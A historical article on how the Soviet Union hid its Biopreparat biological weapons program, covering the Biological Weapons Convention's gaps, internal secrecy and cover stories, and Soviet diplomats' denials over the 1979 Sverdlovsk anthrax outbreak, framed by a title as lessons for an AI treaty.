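# Biopreparat: how a Soviet weapons program was hidden from Soviet diplomats, and what that means for an AI treaty

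## What was Biopreparat, and which treaty did it break?

Biopreparat was a nominally civilian Soviet organization that, from the early 1970s, did much of the research and production for a secret biological weapons program. Biological weapons use bacteria, viruses or toxins to kill or sicken people, animals or crops. The Soviet program was by far the largest of several in the twentieth century, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of a 2012 book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. The program began a major expansion at about the time the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans these weapons, and ran until at least 1992.

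The Soviet Union was one of the BWC's three depositaries, along with the United States and Britain. Depositaries are the governments that keep a treaty's official text and receive other countries' ratifications. Soviet diplomats helped write the BWC, and for years they defended their country's record under it without any official briefing on the program. The case bears on proposals for an AI treaty because the people who answered for Soviet compliance were separate from those who ran the weapons work.

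### What the treaty bans

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of bacteriological weapons in war, but states could still lawfully make and keep them. According to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, the Soviet Union, which ratified the protocol in 1928, interpreted it as a ban on using such weapons first and pursued an offensive program.

The BWC closed the gap. States signed it on April 10, 1972, and it took effect on March 26, 1975. Under Article I, a member may never develop, make, store or acquire germs or toxins of a kind and amount that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The article also bans, without exception, weapons and delivery equipment designed for hostile use. Article II gave members nine months to destroy whatever they had or turn it to peaceful use. Article IV requires each government to prevent forbidden work anywhere on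 its territory.

The treaty does not list forbidden organisms. Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov, a professor of international law, describes the rule in a 2021 note for the United Nations as a test of type, quantity and purpose. An army may develop treatments and protective gear against a dangerous bacterium, and a vaccine institute may grow it, but growing it in amounts that no vaccine could need is a breach. Much therefore depends on the purpose of the work, which is rarely clear from the building. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, points out that the fermenters and laboratories used to make medicines and dairy products could equally serve a weapons program, and that satellite images show little of either.

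A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations under Article V or send a complaint with its evidence to the UN Security Council under Article VI. The Council may then investigate, but the Soviet Union, as a permanent member, could veto an investigation. The treaty created no inspectors. Tuzmukhamedov contrasts it with agreements of the same years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the Soviet-American treaties on strategic nuclear weapons relied on satellites, radar and other remote sensing.

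Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons on July 10, 1969, and its draft was somewhat stronger than the final text. CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019) reprints the draft in full. The Soviet Union at first wanted one treaty for both chemical and biological weapons. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ... Weapons*, the Soviet position changed on March 30, 1971, and on August 5 the two superpowers submitted identical drafts. The UN General Assembly commended the resulting treaty that December by 110 votes to none. France abstained, in part because it thought the international controls inadequate.

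In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, testimony to the US Congress, Leitenberg (2014) says that the two superpowers deleted two key provisions of the British draft, its ban on research and its on-site verification. The draft did bar members from conducting or permitting research aimed at forbidden production. Its verification was more limited than Leitenberg's phrase suggests, because Britain proposed no routine inspections. A state that believed it was under biological attack could complain to the UN Secretary-General, and a companion resolution would have asked him in advance to be ready to investigate. Complaints about any other suspected breach would go to the Security Council. In November 1971 Godber, a British minister, told Parliament that the final text differed from the British draft mainly in dropping an express ban on use and the complaint route to the Secretary-General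 (Hansard, 1971). He also said that the final text stemmed directly from a Soviet redraft.

So even under the British draft, a complaint about secret production would have gone to a Council where Moscow held a veto. Dropping the research ban probably helped violators more. The final text forbids states to "develop" weapons but does not mention research, so a government can describe much early laboratory work as permitted.

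### Washington stops and Moscow expands

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced all methods of biological warfare and limited American work to defense. The White House extended this policy to toxins in February 1970. The United States then destroyed its stocks while American and foreign journalists watched, and began converting its weapons laboratories to cancer research.

The Soviet program might have ended at about the same time. It dated from 1928, and by the late 1960s it was doing badly. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked in Biopreparat, claimed that the military command had considered closing the program (Zilinskas, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, 2016). Many senior officers thought that nuclear weapons had made germ weapons redundant. Soviet biology was also weak. Until 1964 the state had backed the agronomist Trofim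 Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and at the start of the 1970s most Soviet microbiologists did not understand molecular biology.

Two men did most to change this. One was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with good contacts in the West and a second career in the Communist Party. He became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his mid-thirties, and soon afterwards was one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body. He saw that genetic engineering was about to transform biology and that his country would miss it. By Zilinskas's account, he wrote to the party's Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 that the new techniques were vital for biological weapons and so for national defense. He reportedly modeled the letter on a 1938 memorandum urging Stalin to build nuclear weapons. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland (2013)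 list three other scientists as co-authors and call the group's motive "parochial" because they wanted money for molecular genetics.

Former colleagues credit Ovchinnikov with saying that nobody would pay if you offered the Central Committee ten medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas allows that the quotation may be apocryphal. But several weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons and saw them as a way to gain influence and steer funds to scientists he favored. In 1985 Ovchinnikov told the American geneticist Joshua Lederberg that he had won the personal backing of Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, to modernize Soviet biology for medicine and agriculture. He seems not to have mentioned that weapons were part of the bargain.

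General Yefim Smirnov provided the military backing. A physician who had organized the army's medical service in the Second World War and then served as Stalin's minister of health, he ran the military's biological weapons work from the 1950s until 1985. Domaradskij called him its "ideologue par excellence". Smirnov had to win over skeptics in his own ministry, and he could use Ovchinnikov's science to argue that the Americans might build weapons with genetic engineering, so the Soviet Union should too. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably also told fellow generals that the United States had merely moved its program into companies and universities.

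All of this is reconstructed, because the documents of the time remain classified. No outsider has read the memorandum, and Vladimir Pasechnik, the defector who described it, had only heard about it from friends in the Academy. The Central Committee papers that Leitenberg used begin in 1986. These gaps help explain why the accounts give different dates for the founding decisions.

| Date | Step | Account |
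|---|---|---|
| 1969–1971 | The leadership decides on a new, much larger program | Zilinskas |
| 1971 | A top-secret edict gives military biotechnology high priority and orders the creation of Biopreparat | Zilinskas |
| End of 1971 | The Central Committee approves a "massive expansion" | Leitenberg |
| 1972 | The government sets up a secret interagency council to supervise the work | Smithson |
| 1973 | A joint decree of party and government establishes Biopreparat | Smithson |
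| 1973 | The Defense Ministry and the Central Committee establish the 15th Directorate to direct the program | Zilinskas |
| 1974 | A further edict promotes biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry | Zilinskas |

Most of these entries fit together as steps in one process, from approval in principle to working organizations, but they conflict on the origin of Biopreparat itself, which Zilinskas traces to the 1971 edict and Smithson to the 1973 decree. On either date, the order of events makes it hard to see the violation as a slow drift. If Leitenberg is right, the Central Committee approved the expansion within weeks of the General Assembly's vote and a little over three months before the signing. Writers also differ on when the breach began. Zilinskas considers the Soviet Union already in violation of the treaty's main provisions when it signed, while Leitenberg counts from 1975,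 when the treaty took effect. When Moscow ratified the treaty in February 1975, it stated that it possessed no biological weapons.

### Who ran the program

The Defense Ministry directed the program through its 15th Directorate, a small department of the General Staff with its own institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. The directorate also paid for Biopreparat and, according to Smithson, supplied most of its staff. Officially, Biopreparat belonged to the civilian administration for the microbiological industry, and many of its plants did make medicines and veterinary products. Its main weapons institutes were at Obolensk, Koltsovo, Leningrad and Lyubuchany, with a large production plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The Ministry of Agriculture ran a separate program against crops and livestock. The Ministry of Health had its research and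 anti-plague institutes look for promising organisms, and several institutes of the Academy of Sciences contributed research.

Smithson puts the whole program at 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 scientists, engineers and technicians. Roughly 30,000 of them worked in Biopreparat, 15,000 in the 15th Directorate, 10,000 under the Ministry of Agriculture, and the remaining 10,000 or so elsewhere. These numbers are somewhat uncertain because they rest heavily on the memoir of Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, who defected in 1992. The facilities listed ministry by ministry also come to more than 50, so the total must depend on how much weapons work a site had to do before it counted. Leitenberg gives the same range and adds that at least seven or eight of the plants were there to start mass production if a major war seemed likely.

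Several other bodies shaped the program or had to live with it, and they recur throughout this history.

The Politburo was the highest authority in the Soviet state, and a project this large needed its consent. Under Brezhnev, though, the Politburo left most military matters to the Defense Ministry. Once officials learned that Brezhnev favored a plan, they carried it out without question.

The General Staff planned the armed forces and decided what weapons they needed. It also defined the threats those weapons were meant to counter, so it judged the need for its own programs. Zilinskas concludes that the Politburo probably left the substance of the decision on genetic engineering to the General Staff.

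The Military-Industrial Commission (VPK) oversaw the development and procurement of every Soviet weapon, from building the factory to the finished product. Sources disagree about its part in the original decision. Zilinskas thinks the commission had no say at first because the subject was so new, though it later became crucial to the program's survival. According to the University of Maryland slides, it must have had a role. Ovchinnikov was one of the commission's advisers, which supports the slides' account.

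The KGB, the security and intelligence service, guarded the facilities and watched their staff. It also gathered intelligence on foreign programs and obtained materials from abroad. Its officers told the scientists that the United States was still making biological weapons.

The Foreign Ministry negotiated the BWC, and its head, Andrei Gromyko, signed it at the Moscow ceremony, according to a newsreel listing from Net-Film. The ministry then spoke for the Soviet Union at treaty meetings and answered other governments' protests. It had no evident place in the chain that produced weapons. Zilinskas prints a chart of how the Soviet state made weapons decisions in the 1970s, which includes the Politburo, the VPK, the General Staff, nine defense-industrial ministries and even the Academy of Sciences, but not the Foreign Ministry.

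### Why break a treaty one has just signed?

After a decade of interviews, Leitenberg and Zilinskas still list the program's purpose among the questions they could not settle. Three explanations recur, and they work better as accounts of different people's motives than as rival explanations of the whole program.

Some Soviet officials did not believe that the Americans had ended their biological weapons program. When the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former US weapons laboratories in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. The suspicion had some basis. The US Army later reported that its program before 1969 had placed 288 contracts with 73 educational institutions and 440 with 181 firms, so work could conceivably have continued out of sight. An American deception operation had also fed Moscow false hints of a continuing program, although Leitenberg concludes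 from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that it did not affect the decision. Ordinary weapons scientists and many officers probably did distrust the Americans, but this is a less convincing account of what those at the top believed. Zilinskas has no doubt that senior intelligence officials had access to the raw reports and knew that the United States had given up its program, and Leitenberg finds that Soviet intelligence never located a secret American effort in the next two decades.

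For a planner who did believe the Americans, their withdrawal was an opportunity, because a country that alone possessed advanced biological weapons could surprise enemies who had no defense ready. According to Smithson, Biopreparat's director, Yuri Kalinin, held that such weapons offered this advantage at a small fraction of the cost of others. The General Staff believed at the time that the Soviet Union was behind the United States in strategic weapons, and Soviet troops had fought border clashes with China in 1969. Zilinskas also quotes a remark attributed to Brezhnev in 1971, that the Soviet Union would go along with the capitalists for a while to get their credits and technology, and keep building its military strength.

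The weapons did not fit the strategy very well. Leitenberg finds that the Soviet delivery systems could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, which leaves Europe and China as the likely targets. No war plan has come to light. Because the weapons were secret, they could not deter anyone either. The University of Maryland slides suggest that, if the means of delivery were really that weak, this was a procurement program "run amok".

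That possibility gives more weight to the scientists' desire for funding. This explanation has the best support in testimony, since nearly all the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed named Ovchinnikov as the decisive influence. But they were junior to the people who made the decision, and they knew Ovchinnikov far better than they knew the generals. Competition for money explains why someone proposed the program, but not why the state approved it. Explaining the approval requires considering Smirnov, an army used to copying any new American technology, and a Politburo that seldom questioned the military.

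Zilinskas adds that the Soviet leadership had good reason to think it could keep the program secret. The country already had a large civilian industry growing microbes for drugs and food supplements, which gave Biopreparat a believable cover, and the treaty Moscow was about to sign did not provide for inspections.

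## How was the program kept secret inside the Soviet state?

The Soviet state hid the program from most of its own employees through compartmentalization, meaning that each person learned only what their own task required. People without clearance for a project's real purpose received a "legend", an official cover story. According to *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006), the government had a legend for every secret activity, and each presented the activity as peaceful or defensive. The biological weapons program had two legends, one inside the other.

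### Two cover stories

Biopreparat's institutes had two cover stories, according to Leitenberg's slides for CISSM, a security research center at the University of Maryland. The "open legend", meant for people in the nearest town, was that an institute did civilian work. This was partly true, since about 15 percent of the work was civilian, done to maintain the cover. The "closed legend" was that the institute also did secret research on defense against biological attack. Only people with a third degree of access, known as F clearance, learned officially that the work was offensive.

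The closed legend was the more useful of the two because it referred to a real program. The Health Ministry's anti-plague institutes, which protected the country from dangerous infections, also prepared defenses against biological attack under the name Problem 5. Zilinskas gives the example of a regional official who grew curious about a local Biopreparat institute and would be told that its research was defensive and therefore secret. This explained the guards and fences, which a story about medicines could not easily do. It also fitted the BWC's exception for protective work, so an employee who believed the closed legend had no reason to think anyone was breaking the treaty.

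Information passed mostly from Problem 5 to the weapons program. Biopreparat's weapons scientists knew about Problem 5 because they used it as cover. Problem 5's scientists, except possibly some institute directors, knew nothing of the weapons program, although they had orders to report findings of military interest to Biopreparat and the Defense Ministry. Military analysts followed their projects and asked the Health Ministry for whatever they wanted. Officials sometimes took material without asking. Two former anti-plague scientists describe how KGB officers broke into a colleague's office safe in Rostov and took all his handwritten research notes.

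Smithson, who has interviewed more than 100 Soviet weapons scientists, counts four levels of access where Leitenberg counts three.

| What a person learned | Leitenberg's slides for CISSM | Smithson |
|---|---|---|
| The work is ordinary civilian research | Open legend | First level |
| The work is secret and defends against an American weapons program | Closed legend | Second level |
| The work is offensive, with an overview of some of the weapons | F clearance | Third level |
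| Details of particular weapons programs and some of the links between them | F clearance | Fourth level |

People learned things in the same order in both counts, which probably differ only because Smithson divides the top group in two. Neither author matches the levels this way, and practice may have varied between institutes. Smithson adds that scientists signed a secrecy pledge at every level and that few ever knew the full scope of the work even in their own institute.

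According to Leitenberg's slides, 30 of the 4,200 employees at Vector, the virus center at Koltsovo, held F clearance, or 0.7 percent. The total presumably includes guards, mechanics and cooks, so the share among scientists must have been higher. If the same rate held for all of the roughly 30,000 people in Biopreparat's weapons work, only about 210 would have had official knowledge of its purpose, but no source gives the figure for the other institutes.

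Clearance also shows only what the state told people. Smithson describes young scientists who took what looked like ordinary research jobs, such as studying how viruses cause disease. They found it odd that they could not talk to colleagues in the next laboratory, and noticed unusually heavy security around nearby buildings. Most suspected a military purpose but did not dare to ask. The best eventually gained access to the second level, and one vomited within minutes of hearing what the work was. The official account at that level was still defensive, so at least some recruits saw through the closed legend as soon as they heard it.

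### Names, papers and police

Officials also used code names to keep biological weapons out of ordinary paperwork. Politburo and Central Committee documents referred to them as "special problems", so a clerk who handled a document would not learn what it was about. Institutes used post office box numbers as names, as did Biopreparat (P.O. Box A-1063) and the 15th Directorate (P.O. Box A-1968).

*Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) describes how Ken Alibek was recruited. In 1975 a man in civilian clothes visited the medical institute in Tomsk where Alibek was training as a military doctor. He offered Alibek a job that had "something to do with biological defense" and told him not to tell even his parents about the conversation. Alibek later learned that the visitor was a colonel in Biopreparat's personnel division. At graduation Alibek heard that he would be working for the Council of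 Ministers, the Soviet government, and assumed he would be in Moscow. His letter of assignment gave only a post office box. An officer told him in person that he was going to Omutninsk, a remote town in western Russia, and told him not to repeat it.

Alibek's new commander reprimanded him for arriving in uniform. The site officially made pesticides, its gate guards wore plain clothes, and workers in its production building did not know why the young graduates were there. Later, Alibek carried two internal passports, one identifying him as a civilian employee of Biopreparat and the other showing his military rank.

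Each institute had two KGB departments, the First and the Second. According to Leitenberg's slides, they handled security, kept the documents and records, and controlled all communications. A scientist who wanted to consult a file or write to another institute therefore had to go through the KGB. Alibek once travelled five hours by train to post a letter to his father, hoping the KGB would not open it, and still kept the wording vague.

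Smithson reports that every ministry involved, except the Defense Ministry, had separate directorates, offices and planning committees for the weapons work. Gosplan, the state economic planning agency, had a special department for the program's budget, run by a general because the leadership considered the figures too secret for civilian planners. The Justice Ministry had special courts, judges and lawyers for cases that involved the facilities or their staff. As a result, a senior official at the Health Ministry or Gosplan might never see a plan, budget or lawsuit that mentioned the program.

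### Why the program was more secret than nuclear weapons

Zilinskas writes in his 2016 paper that the biological program was classified even more highly than the nuclear program. The Soviet Union could lawfully own nuclear weapons, he explains, but biological weapons were about to become illegal, so the state could not acknowledge them in any way. He compares the program's F clearance to the American Sensitive Compartmented Information category, which restricts material to named people even among those with top-secret clearance. Very few officers or civilian officials held F clearance in the years when the leadership decided to expand the program.

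Soviet leaders had been less careful when the weapons were legal. In 1938 the defense commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, said publicly that the country was "fully prepared" to use poison gas and bacteria against an enemy who used them first. His colleagues thought this a gross indiscretion, because Soviet propaganda held that only capitalist states had such weapons. In 1956 another defense minister, Georgi Zhukov, announced that Moscow could use biological weapons in the next war, according to Alibek and Handelman. After 1972 either remark would have amounted to admitting a treaty violation. Since the treaty had no inspectors, its main practical effect on the program in these years may have been to make it more secret.

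The secrecy was effective even among people who knew other military secrets. Between 1990 and 1993, John Hines and his colleagues interviewed former senior Soviet planners and analysts about strategy and weapons. Zilinskas estimates that about 90 percent of the material they recorded is about nuclear weapons and the rest is about chemical and conventional weapons. He did not find the words "biology" or "biological" anywhere in its two volumes. The planners may not have known about the program, or they may have been unwilling to talk. Zilinskas leans toward the first explanation, and thinks it highly likely that only a few people in the General Staff knew even about the older, smaller program when officials were discussing whether to expand it.

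### Who took part in the decisions

In Zilinskas's chart of weapons decisions, the Politburo and the VPK set and coordinated policy together with the Defense Council, the Council of Ministers and the Central Committee's defense-industry department. The Defense Ministry and the industrial ministries carried out that policy, supported by well over 40 research institutes.

The chart shows that diplomats had no regular part in decisions about any kind of weapon, so nobody needed a special order to exclude them from the biological program. Individual diplomats may have heard about it, but their jobs gave them no routine way to learn of it. The Foreign Ministry's absence from the chart does not prove that anyone deliberately kept it out of the program. The chart is a general model that fits missiles and tanks better than biological weapons, and it also omits the ministries of Health and Agriculture,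 which both did weapons work.

The group involved in biological weapons was much smaller than the chart suggests. None of the nine industrial ministries or their institutes worked in modern biotechnology. Zilinskas concludes that the VPK and the party's defense-industry department probably had no part in the first decision. If he is right, the only participants were Ovchinnikov, Smirnov, a few General Staff officers, and Brezhnev with some of his colleagues.

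Brezhnev left most military matters to the Defense Ministry, so he was unlikely to examine the plan closely. Andrian Danilevich, a general and a leading authority on Soviet strategy, told Hines that Brezhnev disliked thinking about military questions and trembled when he had to decide during an exercise whether to use nuclear weapons. Vitaly Tsygichko, a senior analyst at a systems-research institute of the Academy of Sciences, said that weapons building had essentially no political oversight under Brezhnev. Both men were talking about the armed forces in general, and mostly about nuclear weapons, but the Politburo probably did not watch a more secret and less familiar program more carefully.

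Smithson's account gives the top leaders a somewhat larger role. One Politburo member was responsible for the defense industry, and successive general secretaries received briefings on the "special problems" and authorized the key directives. The two accounts are compatible if the leaders approved what the military put before them and could not independently check it. Leitenberg's slides come close to this view, describing a policy made by the 15th Directorate, the VPK and two or three members of the Central Committee's staff, with no oversight from elsewhere in the government.

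### What the staff knew about the treaty

*Pravda*, the Communist Party's daily, reported that the BWC had taken effect but did not print Article I, which contains the ban, or Article II, which requires members to destroy their stocks. A weapons scientist who relied on *Pravda* would have known that there was a treaty on biological weapons, but not exactly what it prohibited.

People in the program seem to have heard different things about the treaty depending on who employed them. According to Leitenberg's slides, scientists at the Defense Ministry's institutes learned of the treaty along with a reason to disregard it, namely that the Americans were making these weapons and Soviet scientists had to defend the Motherland. Biopreparat's scientists maintain that nobody told them about the treaty. They had to attend KGB briefings on the supposed American program, at which the officers never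 presented any evidence. Some of the scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had found these briefings tendentious and a crude appeal to patriotism.

Alibek's experience contradicts the claim that Biopreparat's staff were never told about the treaty. Soon after he reached Omutninsk in 1975, a KGB officer called the recruits in one at a time. The officer told Alibek that an international treaty banned making biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had signed it. The Americans had signed it too, he said, but "we believe that the Americans are lying." Alibek said he believed so too. The conversation took five minutes, and no official raised a question of ethics with him for the rest of his career.

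The officer's argument did not fit the cover story. The recruits had just received forms describing their research as defensive, and the BWC allowed defensive research. American cheating mattered only if the Soviet side was going to cheat too. Alibek writes that he had already assumed the recruiter in Tomsk was not telling the whole truth, since people who grew up in the Soviet Union were used to a gap between official words and their meaning. Over drinks in Omutninsk's only restaurant, the young scientists argued constantly about the work ahead.

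Alibek was an army officer, so he may have received the military version of the briefing while his civilian colleagues did not. That would reconcile most of the testimony. But the 15th Directorate supplied much of Biopreparat's staff, and if its officers generally received the same briefing, many people in the organization knew of the treaty from the beginning. Former weapons scientists also have an obvious motive for saying that nobody told them they were breaking international law.

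Igor Domaradskij, who headed Biopreparat's research council, scorned the idea that people did not understand what the work was for. Leitenberg's slides quote him as saying that anyone who didn't would still have had milk on their lips, a Russian expression for being a child. But the purpose would have been plainer to someone in his position than to a technician with a single task. He was also referring only to the work's purpose, and a person could easily guess that an institute was developing weapons without knowing that an international treaty prohibited them.

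Information also leaked between compartments. Biopreparat scientists learned about the wider program from military colleagues who talked while they worked together or relaxed. Alibek found he could learn more from a cigarette break with visiting officers than from a month of official memos.

Many employees guessed the truth about the program, but it stayed secret because they could do little with a guess. They had no documents because the KGB kept them. Smithson notes that censors reviewed everything in print and on the air, the Soviet parliament approved what the party had already decided, and protection for whistleblowers was unthinkable. Many scientists objected to the work in private but believed they would suffer badly if they quit. Vladimir Pasechnik, the first senior scientist to tell the outside world about the program, had to defect to do so.

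Russian law still discourages former employees from talking. According to Leitenberg and Zilinskas, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, disclosing information about the old offensive program is a crime. Most of the testimony about legends and clearances therefore comes from Biopreparat employees who defected or chose to speak, and almost none comes from the Defense Ministry's own institutes, where the rules may have been different.

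### What secrecy cost the program

Secrecy made the weapons harder to develop. The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), who has studied several biological weapons programs, argues in *Barriers to bioweapons* that materials, documents and trained people are not enough for success, and that much of the outcome depends on intangible factors. One of these is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists can never fully write down. They acquire it by working directly with each other, often over years. Soviet institutes forbade this kind of contact when they told scientists not to speak to the laboratory next door.

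She developed the argument in a 2014 book, which Eden, Egert and colleagues review and debate in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (2016). Egert quotes her as writing that keeping a program covert "dramatically raises the financial cost" and also harms its scientific results. The money went partly on duplication and disguise, such as the civilian production at weapons institutes and the parallel offices in the ministries. On the scientific harm, Eden summarizes her finding that Soviet staff concentrated on following the correct procedures and sometimes faked their results. Secrecy was one of four causes, along with rigid central planning, shortages and political interference. It would have contributed because a false result is more likely to go undetected when few people have permission to check it.

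Compartmentalization also separated the scientists from the people who would use their work. None of the former scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had the clearance to know how the military planned to use biological weapons, so they could offer only educated guesses. Not knowing this would also have made it hard for them to tell whether the weapons they were building were useful. Alibek had been in the program for about thirteen years before he met anyone from the General Staff group responsible for arming bombers and missiles. In his slides, Leitenberg rejects Alibek's account of the missile plan discussed at that meeting, so Alibek's memory of it may not be reliable in every detail.

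The program's results were modest for its size. According to Leitenberg's slides, every agent the Soviet Union produced and stockpiled belonged to the first generation, which predated genetic engineering. The new agents that had justified the expansion in the early 1970s were ready only by 1990, when the program had little time left. Alibek estimated that the state spent close to a billion dollars on biological weapons that year.

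It is uncertain how much of this disappointment secrecy explains, because Soviet genetics was also starting from very far behind. Jacques Hymans, another of the reviewers, asks how the program accomplished anything if its organization was as bad as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley believes. He suggests that its size and fragmentation may have helped by giving scientists room to work without constant interference from Moscow. In Iraq's much smaller program, by contrast, scientists could not avoid Saddam Hussein's inner circle. The American program also fits her argument poorly. It was legal, and in the 1960s it published a good deal of its research, yet Egert notes that after almost three decades it had not produced a weapon that suited the military's needs. Biological weapons seem to have been hard to develop under any system. Secrecy very likely made the Soviet effort slower and more expensive, but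 nobody has been able to measure by how much.

Secrecy also left the Soviet leadership dependent on the program's managers for information. In May 1990 Mikhail Gorbachev, by then president, asked for an account of the program from Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the defense industry. Leitenberg's slides list Gorbachev among only four people who knew everything about the program. But Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, uses Kremlin papers kept by a Central Committee staff member to show that the memo Gorbachev received was highly selective. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials were lying to each other as well as to the world, and that they deceived the president too.

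## How did Soviet diplomats answer accusations of cheating?

On June 24, 1975, three months after the BWC took effect, the Soviet representative at the disarmament committee in Geneva told other governments that his country had none of the agents, toxins, weapons, equipment or means of delivery that Article I forbids. Moscow had said much the same when it ratified the treaty that February. The false claim was useful because members had until late December to destroy their stocks, and a country that declared it had none would have nothing to destroy in front of witnesses.

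Later officials treated the statement as fact. The Foreign Ministry cited it in a 1980 reply as evidence of compliance. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1980) gives the reply in English. As late as 1992, the Russian Defense Ministry told the newspaper *Izvestia* that all work on biological weapons had stopped in 1975, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia Rejects Germ Charges*.

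### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals, began dying of anthrax, a bacterial disease that mostly affects livestock. At least 68 died, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a guide to declassified American documents. Many victims worked at a ceramics factory next to Compound 19, which housed the 15th Directorate's Sverdlovsk institute.

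The news took six months to reach the West. In October 1979 a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt printed a short report that a germ accident had killed thousands, and early in 1980 it added that an explosion at a secret military installation had released anthrax. American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring of 1979. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and signs that the defense minister, Dmitri Ustinov, had visited the city.

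In the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* (1980), American intelligence agencies blamed the outbreak on an accident at the military site and saw a "high probability" that the site still had an active weapons program. A leak alone would not prove a breach of the treaty, so they relied on the number of victims, which suggested far more bacteria than a peaceful purpose could need. The State Department dissented in part, agreeing that weapons stocks were involved but finding the evidence too weak to show current production.

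The US embassy in Moscow raised the matter on March 17, 1980, in the last week of the BWC's first review conference in Geneva. Viktor Komplektov, head of the Foreign Ministry's USA department, insisted on seeing an American diplomat before noon on March 20. He delivered the ministry's reply orally and handed over a copy.

Komplektov first said that the appropriate Soviet institutions guaranteed compliance with the treaty, and repeated the 1975 claim. He then confirmed that there had been an outbreak but attributed it to natural causes. Anthrax had spread among animals, he said, and people had caught the intestinal form of the disease from meat sold in breach of veterinary rules. He added that the press had carried warnings, that nobody had imposed a quarantine, and that none of this had any bearing on the BWC. He spent the rest of the statement accusing the United States of using an invented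 pretext to "cast a shadow" on an important treaty in the middle of its review conference, which he said weakened arms control and worked against peace. The American diplomat denied any such intention and said that the growing evidence had to be raised before the conference ended. As he left, Komplektov complained that everything the US ambassador had said in private on March 17 had appeared in the press within a day.

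In their reply, Soviet officials admitted the deaths, which émigrés had already reported, and disputed only the cause. The Foreign Ministry probably did not work out the veterinary details by itself in three days, but it is not clear who supplied them. Komplektov began his statement by saying that the ministry "is instructed" to make it. Someone higher up may have approved the text, or the phrase may have been a diplomatic formula.

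The state news agency, TASS, was harsher. Its March 24 article "A Germ of Lying" accused the United States of spurring the arms race and raising international tension. Détente, the easing of superpower relations in the 1970s, was already collapsing after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, so the charge that Washington was making things worse had some appeal in the West too. Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?* treated the affair as another example of the Carter administration overreacting and sending conflicting signals.

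On March 28 the United States rejected the explanation and proposed confidential talks between American and Soviet medical and veterinary specialists. Douglas Hurd, a British minister, supported the proposal in April and told Parliament that some features of the reports remained "puzzling" (Hansard, 1980). In June the scientists' organization Pugwash (1980) wrote to Viktor Israelyan, the chief Soviet delegate to the disarmament committee, to propose a separate meeting of scientists. But Sverdlovsk was closed to foreigners, and nobody could disprove the meat story without a visit.

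Soviet delegates to the conference had worked with Britain and the United States to write a paper on how new science, including genetic engineering, affected the BWC. Hurd described this work in a parliamentary answer of March 19 in Hansard (1980). Whether or not they knew it, the Soviet diplomats were helping to assess a danger that their own government's weapons program was creating.

### Doctors present the evidence

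The 1980 explanation contained few details that an outsider could check. Starting in 1986, Soviet health officials provided many more, first to an American scientist.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, had examined the American evidence in 1980 at the CIA's request. He had a good scientific reason to take the meat story seriously, which he explains in Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*. Textbooks of the time said that anthrax took five to seven days to develop, so a passing cloud of bacteria would have been expected to cause cases for only about a week. New cases had appeared for six weeks, which contaminated meat could explain because people might have kept it in their refrigerators and eaten it later.

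Meselson had been asking to visit Sverdlovsk since 1983. According to the Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Chronology*, a Soviet official refused the proposal in May 1986. On August 24, Soviet officials invited him to Moscow instead, at Soviet expense. Three days earlier, the US embassy had delivered a formal protest about Soviet violations of the BWC, and the treaty's second review conference was due to open on September 8. In the State Department's *Visit to Moscow of Professor Matthew Meselson* (1986), embassy diplomats noted the timing and wondered whether the invitation was the start of an effort to put the Sverdlovsk affair to rest.

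Meselson met Pyotr Burgasov, a deputy minister of health, and three other doctors who had worked in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. They told him that 96 people had fallen ill and 64 had died. They said that after a harsh winter, eleven plants in the area were making animal feed from slaughterhouse waste. One had failed to sterilize 29 tons of feed, which private buyers bought between March 24 and 29. According to the doctors, livestock ate the feed, and people then ate meat from those animals. The first patient entered hospital on April 4, and laboratory tests showed anthrax on April 10. The doctors showed Meselson autopsy reports and photographs, and gave him a Health Ministry report and about a dozen warning notices that officials had posted in the city.

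The account was false about the cause but nearly right about the number of deaths. Meselson told the embassy that it seemed coherent, though he had no way of knowing whether it was true. He asked Burgasov why Moscow had waited so long, and Burgasov answered that the Soviet side had not wanted an embarrassing public exchange about a national tragedy. When Meselson asked to see the suspect military site, Burgasov said it was outside his jurisdiction.

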